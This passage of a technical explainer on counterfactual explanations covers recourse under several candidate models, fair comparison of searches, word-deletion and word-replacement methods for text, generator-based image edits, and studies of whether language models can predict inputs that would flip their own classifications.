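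When the bank has the candidate models, it can look for the nearest input that all of them approve. For the two loan models, this is (1.71, 1.71), where their boundaries cross. It is only 1% further away than the nearest input that either model approves on its own in straight-line distance, but 14% further in l1 distance.

Finding one change that many models accept can require a much larger change. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) describes a method for finding a single change within a budget that every model accepts. The method repeatedly finds the best change for a weighted mixture of the models, then gives more weight to the models on which that change did worst. On German credit data with 24 linear models and a budget of 2 standardised units, an average of 92.5% of the models would accept a refused applicant who could make a separate change for each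 model. Only 57.2% of refused applicants had a single change that all 24 models would accept. The method succeeded for 57.1%, so nearly all its failures occurred because no such change existed within the budget. With a budget of 5, it succeeded for 99.7%.

The burden also differed between groups. On a credit dataset called Give Me Some Credit, doubling the budget narrowed the gap in success rates between people under 40 and older people from 36.7 to 19.6 percentage points. On data about reoffending, doubling the budget widened the gap between women and men from 7.0 to 16.5 points.

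New models may reject a change that every known model accepts. Jabbari tested the smallest change that 12 neural networks all accepted, and 50 newly trained networks all accepted it in only 0% to 2% of cases. Requiring all 50 to accept is a very demanding test, because even if each network accepted a change with 90% probability, independently of the rest, all 50 would accept it only 0.5% of the time. An applicant usually faces one replacement model, so the share of new models that accept the change would be more relevant.

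BetaRCE trains a group of networks on resampled data, finds an enemy with Growing Spheres, and runs a second Growing Spheres search from there. The search stops at 95% confidence that at least 90% of such networks would approve. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) similarly lets the user set the minimum average probability that a group of models must give the wanted class. Raising that minimum moves the enemy further from the boundary.

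The extra distance can be worthwhile for advice, but understanding the current decision still requires the nearest enemy. None of the studies Jiang and colleagues surveyed tested with users whether the protection is worth the larger change.

### What makes a comparison unfair

Both searches must measure distance in the same units. If each model scales its inputs differently, the enemies must be converted back to the original units before they are compared. Embeddings from different encoders have no common units. If one encoder produces numbers twice as large as another, every distance doubles, and a fixed search radius reaches only half as far relative to the data. Gemou and colleagues found that rescaling hardly affected their results for data support, but that check doesn't cover the search radius.

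A fixed number of steps can also favour one model. Multiplying the new loan model's weights and threshold by 10 gives a model that approves if 40 × income + 30 × savings is at least 120, which leaves every decision the same. A gradient search with $\eta$ = 0.01 needs 20 steps to reach the original boundary but only 2 after the multiplication, because each step is ten times as long. With a limit of 10 steps, the search would succeed only on the multiplied version.

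The same could happen with classifier heads whose weights differ in size. Gemou and colleagues found that their rankings stayed broadly stable when they switched between plain gradient steps and Adam, which largely cancels the effect of weight size. Changing the step size or the radius affected the rankings more. Weight size could therefore explain some of the differences between their models, but probably not all of them.

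When the search is random, a difference between two models is convincing only if it exceeds the usual difference between runs on one model. Testing both models on the same random points removes much of this run-to-run variation. Drawing a conclusion about two types of model, rather than two particular models, also requires training several of each type.

Testing each model's enemy on the other model can reveal that a search stopped too far away. Suppose the search returns (1.72, 1.75) for the current model, at distance 1.04, and (2, 2) for the new one, at distance 1.41. The new model also approves (1.72, 1.75), which scores 12.13, so its nearest enemy is at most 1.04 away. It appeared to require a much larger change from the applicant only because the search missed this closer point.

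## Text, images and language models

In the loan example, savings can rise by 0.01 and the result still describes a plausible applicant. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because no word lies 1% of the way from "dull" to "engaging".

For text and images, distance in raw features also no longer reflects difference in meaning. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace almost every word and preserve it. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes nearly every pixel value, but a viewer sees the same picture.

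Most possible edits also produce nonsense. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 109,989 ways to replace one word of an 11-word sentence and about 5.5 billion ways to replace two, so a search needs a source of sensible candidates. The earliest method for text avoided the problem by only deleting words, and later ones use a language model to propose replacements.

### Removing words

Martens and Provost's explanation of a document $D$ is a set of words $E$ whose removal changes the class, where removing only part of the set would not:

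$$f(D \setminus E) \neq f(D), \qquad f(D \setminus E') = f(D) \;\text{ for every } E' \subsetneq E$$

Removing every occurrence of a word from a text sets that word's feature to zero, so the search only has to choose which words to remove. *Counterfactual explanation algorithms for behavioral and textual data* treats a set of words as a counterfactual explanation if removing them changes the predicted class.

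Take a sentence that Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, use as an example: "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." Suppose a classifier adds up word weights and calls a review negative if the total is at least 2. "Dull" has weight 3, "predictable" and "failed" have 2 each, "engage" has −1, and the other words have 0. The total is 6, so the review is negative. Martens and Provost's algorithm, SEDC, then works as follows:

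1. Remove each of the 10 different words on its own. The class never changes, but removing "dull" lowers the total the most, to 3.
2. Remove "dull" together with each of the other 9 words. Removing "dull" and "predictable" leaves a total of 1, and so does removing "dull" and "failed". Either pair makes the review positive.
3. Record both pairs, skip every larger set that contains one of them, and continue from the most promising remaining set until a limit on the number of rounds.

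SEDC finds both pairs in 19 queries, although there are 1,023 possible sets of words. Martens and Provost prove that for a linear model, the first explanation SEDC finds is as small as possible. With other models, a smaller one may exist.

Martens and Provost tested SEDC on web pages that a linear support vector machine had classified as adult content, using a vocabulary of 73,730 words. With a limit of 30 words per explanation, SEDC explained 84% of the pages, and the smallest explanations averaged 15 words. People had labeled some of these pages "not adult", but the words in the explanations strongly suggested that those labels were wrong.

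Deleting words works less well for explaining why a page was not assigned to a class. Martens and Provost point out that the page may contain none of the many word combinations that would have put it there.

The smallest deletion can also mislead readers about which words a prediction depends on. If a model assigns a class only when several words appear together, removing any one of them changes the class. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (2023) proves that the smallest deletion is then whichever of these words occurs least often in the document. A reader who sees only that word won't know that the others were needed too. SEDC could be more informative by listing each word as a separate explanation.

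The opposite problem arises when a text contains more evidence than the model needs. *Double Trouble* (2021) gives the example "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age". Removing any one of its seven words leaves the prediction at "positive" with a confidence of 1.0. Such scores give almost no guidance to a search that picks the word with the largest effect.

Deletion also breaks the grammar. Without "dull" and "predictable", the example becomes "The movie was and failed to engage the audience". The broken grammar doesn't affect a classifier that only counts words, but a neural network that uses word order may change its prediction because of it.

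### Replacing words

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, replace words instead of deleting them. They first train an editor, a language model that fills gaps in a text, to write words that fit both the surrounding text and a given class. The search then has four steps:

1. Choose the words to change. MiCE uses the classifier's gradient to rank them by influence and blanks out the top ones. With only black-box access, one could remove each word in turn and see how much the score changes.
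2. Give the editor the remaining text and the wanted class, and sample 15 ways to fill the gaps.
3. Submit each version to the classifier. If the class changes, try blanking out fewer words, and if it doesn't, try more. MiCE keeps the three most promising versions and edits them for up to three rounds.
4. Keep the smallest edit that changes the class.

Suppose the editor turns the example into "The movie was funny, original, and managed to engage the audience". If "funny" and "original" have weight −2 and "managed" has −1, the total is −6 and the review is classified as positive. We can then try to undo each change, as in the second stage of Growing Spheres. Restoring "failed" raises the total to −3, and then restoring "predictable" raises it to 1, but the review is still classified as positive. Restoring "dull" too would bring back the original review, so the result is "The movie was funny,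 predictable, and failed to engage the audience".

Replacing one word was enough, while deletion took two, because the replacement removes evidence for the first class and "funny" adds evidence for the other. Most readers would still call the edited review negative, so the explanation also shows that the classifier relies too heavily on single words.

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on three tasks. The share of words changed is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements divided by the length of the original.

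| Task | Class changed | Words changed | Words changed with random gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 17% | 26% |
| Newsgroup topics | 99% | 26% | 38% |
| Reading comprehension | 92% | 33% | 44% |

Using gradients to choose which words to change clearly helped, and so did giving the editor the target class. On film reviews, an editor that was never given the target class changed 37% of the words. One edit took about 15 seconds.

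A general-purpose language model can replace the trained editor. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) ask one to edit the text, then run the result through the classifier, a BERT model. If the class stays the same, they return the failed edit to the language model with feedback, such as the classifier's confidence or the language model's own written criticism, and ask for another attempt. They stop as soon as the class changes, because further rounds can undo the change.

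With Llama 3.3 70B as the editor and written criticism as feedback, this method changed the predicted topic of 90% of news articles, compared with 42% for a method that prompts the same model only once. Its edited articles were less similar to the originals, at 0.53 instead of 0.71 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. The average includes failed edits, which can change too little and so stay close to the original, and this may explain part of the gap.

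These methods can all miss a smaller edit if the editor never proposes it. The studies measure how close an edit is to the original, but they can't measure how much closer it could have been, because nobody can check every possible sentence.

### Editing an image through a generator

Changing pixels independently tends to produce noise, as in the altered 8s that Growing Spheres found. A search through an image generator $G$ changes the latent code instead, which moves many pixels together. It works as follows:

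1. Find a code $z_0$ whose image $G(z_0)$ is as close as possible to the original image $x$.
2. Submit $G(z_0)$ to the classifier. If it gets a different class from $x$, the copy is too poor to use.
3. Change the code, generate an image and submit it. Someone with access to both networks can follow the gradient, and someone with only predictions can sample codes around $z_0$.
4. Keep the code closest to $z_0$ whose image gets the other class.

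Random sampling works better on codes than on pixels because codes are shorter. With a code of 20 numbers, the $\sqrt{d}$ factor for a random direction is about 4.5, compared with 28 for 784 pixels. However, two nearby codes can produce very different images, so the distance between the images also needs checking.

The difference that a viewer sees has two parts:

$$G(z') - x = \underbrace{G(z_0) - x}_{\text{copying error}} + \underbrace{G(z') - G(z_0)}_{\text{change made by the search}}$$

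The second part can include changes that the classifier ignores, because the generator reproduces whatever tended to occur together in its training images. Suppose a classifier reports pneumonia if one patch of a chest X-ray is brighter than 0.5, and ignores the rest of the image. The X-ray also has a label in the corner. In the generator's training images, the label was always half as bright as the patch, so the generator can only produce images of the form $(z, z/2)$, where $z$ is the brightness of the patch and $z/2$ is the brightness of the label.

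| Image | Patch | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Generator's closest copy | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Nearest generated enemy | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The patch is 0.30 darker than in the original and the label is 0.40 darker, so the largest visible change is in a part of the image that the classifier doesn't use. Half of the label's change is copying error, which we could remove by comparing the enemy with the generator's copy instead of the original, but the other half would remain. If we paste the original label into the enemy, the classifier still predicts no pneumonia, so the label didn't need to change.

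A generator can also hide the features a classifier uses. If the classifier relies on a bright label next to a dark patch, but the generator cannot produce images with that combination, its explanations will never show it.

Gemou and colleagues ran their search on embeddings, which produces no image to show the reader. They warn that an embedding that is classified differently is not automatically a meaningful alternative to the original input.

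### Asking a language model about itself

After classifying a case, a language model can also write a changed version that it predicts it would classify differently. This is quick, but the prediction may be wrong.

Suppose a language model decides loans exactly as the bank's formula does. It might answer "income 5, savings 5" if asked what would have reversed the refusal of the applicant at (1, 1). This input scores 35 and would be approved, but it is 5.66 away from the applicant, while the nearest approved input is only 1 away. If asked for the smallest change, the model might answer "income 1.2, savings 1.2". This answer is false because the input scores 8.4, which is too low for approval.

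Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found both errors in seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1 (32B and 70B), Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. They used three tasks with two to four features, put into words:

- whether a person earns over $50,000, given age and education
- whether a house costs over $1.5 million, given its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors
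- whether a patient has heart disease, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol

Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so Mayne and colleagues could have every model classify all of them. They therefore knew each model's whole decision boundary and, for any input, could look up the nearest one that the model classified differently.

After each prediction, researchers asked the model to revise the data so that it would have predicted the other class. In one prompt, they set no limit on the changes. In the other, they asked for the smallest change, explained how to compute Gower distance, and added that the revision "should fall just the other side of your internal decision boundary".

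The table averages their results over the seven models. Excess distance is how much further the model's answer was from the original input than the nearest enemy was, on a scale where 1 is the greatest distance between any two inputs. It is computed only for answers that changed the class.

| Task | Free edit: class changed | Free edit: excess distance | Minimal edit: class changed | Minimal edit: excess distance |
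|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

Free edits nearly always changed the prediction but were much larger than necessary. When o3 had to edit a house's details so that it would be classified as expensive, 46% of its answers were the largest house possible, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. A reader would learn almost nothing from these answers about where the boundary lies.

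Minimal edits usually stopped short of the boundary. The highest success rate was 67%, for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on income. The small excess distances in the last column make the models look better than they are, because most successes came from inputs already close to the boundary. On average, the models found an exact nearest enemy in 14.9% of cases with the minimal prompt and 2.9% with the free one.

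Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. Unstable predictions explain little, because 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question. Difficulty calculating distances doesn't explain the strongest models' failures, since o3 always picked the nearest of four inputs in a separate test.

A more likely cause is that the models did not try to predict their own answers. In 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces on house prices, the model never explicitly predicted its own answer, and it often treated the boundary as belonging to some other model. Telling it to propose several edits and predict its own answer to each raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that standard training doesn't reward models for predicting their own behaviour.

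### Larger models and longer texts

Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The tasks were to judge whether a film review is positive and whether one statement follows from another. Each model classified a text, edited it minimally to reverse its own prediction, and then classified the edited text.

Larger models succeeded far more often. Averaged over three prompts, the smallest Llama model reversed its prediction for 4% of film reviews and the largest for 89%. Across all settings, success rates rose by an average of about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. On film reviews, however, the rate levelled off by the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which reached 90%. On the other task, that model reached only 63%, compared with 89% for the largest.

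Model size had little effect on how close the edits stayed to the original, and the prompt mattered more. When the model had to list the words behind its prediction and then change only those, its edits were the closest in 15 of 20 settings. They also overlapped most with passages that people had marked as evidence, again in 15 of 20.

This prompt did better than the basic prompt in 11 of 20 settings and had a slightly higher average success rate (63% compared with 62%), but it did worse for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks. These results don't clearly support Kalyvas and colleagues' conclusion that the prompt makes edits less likely to reverse the prediction. Keeping the original prediction in the conversation gave the highest average success rate, 65%.

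The two studies got very different results for minimal edits. Llama 3.1 70B reversed 82% to 96% of its predictions in Kalyvas's tests, while the closely related Llama 3.3 70B reversed only 10% to 25% with Mayne's minimal prompt. The models are the same size, so the gap probably comes from the tasks. A small change to a number can fall short of the boundary, whereas replacing "dull" with "engaging" is already a large change. Mayne's prompt also explicitly asked for an answer just across the boundary.

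The studies also measure minimality differently. Kalyvas and colleagues measure how much of the original text survives, which doesn't show whether a smaller edit would have worked. In one of their illustrations, the edit replaces or deletes 7 of the review's 11 words to produce "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The classifier with word weights needed only one replacement. High success rates on text are therefore compatible with Mayne's finding that successful edits tend to change more than necessary.

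The two studies' results on model size are also compatible. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and much of the improvement that Kalyvas and colleagues measured was among models smaller than that.

### Checking the answer in a fresh query

An external search runs the model on each candidate input and records the class, so any answer it finds has been shown to change the classification. In a self-report, the model proposes an edit without this test. A convincing reason for the edit doesn't show that the model would classify the edited input differently.

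The test must take place in a new conversation, because the original one still contains the model's first prediction and its claim about the edit, both of which can influence its next answer. The new query should contain only the edited case, with the same question and settings as the first. If the model's answers vary between runs, the original and the edited case each need several queries.

A self-report that passes is valid, but it may still change more of the input than necessary. The user can start an ordinary search from it, undoing the changes one at a time and querying the model again after each. If a self-report fails, the user can return it to the model for another attempt, as Wang and colleagues do.

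The success rates in both studies of self-reports come from older models. The newest models that Mayne and colleagues tested date from April 2025. Kalyvas and colleagues published in September 2026 but tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, which are older still. The figures for MiCE and iFlip describe explanations of RoBERTa and BERT classifiers, which are also much older than today's leading language models. These rates may not hold for a current frontier model, but anyone who can query one can run the same test on it.
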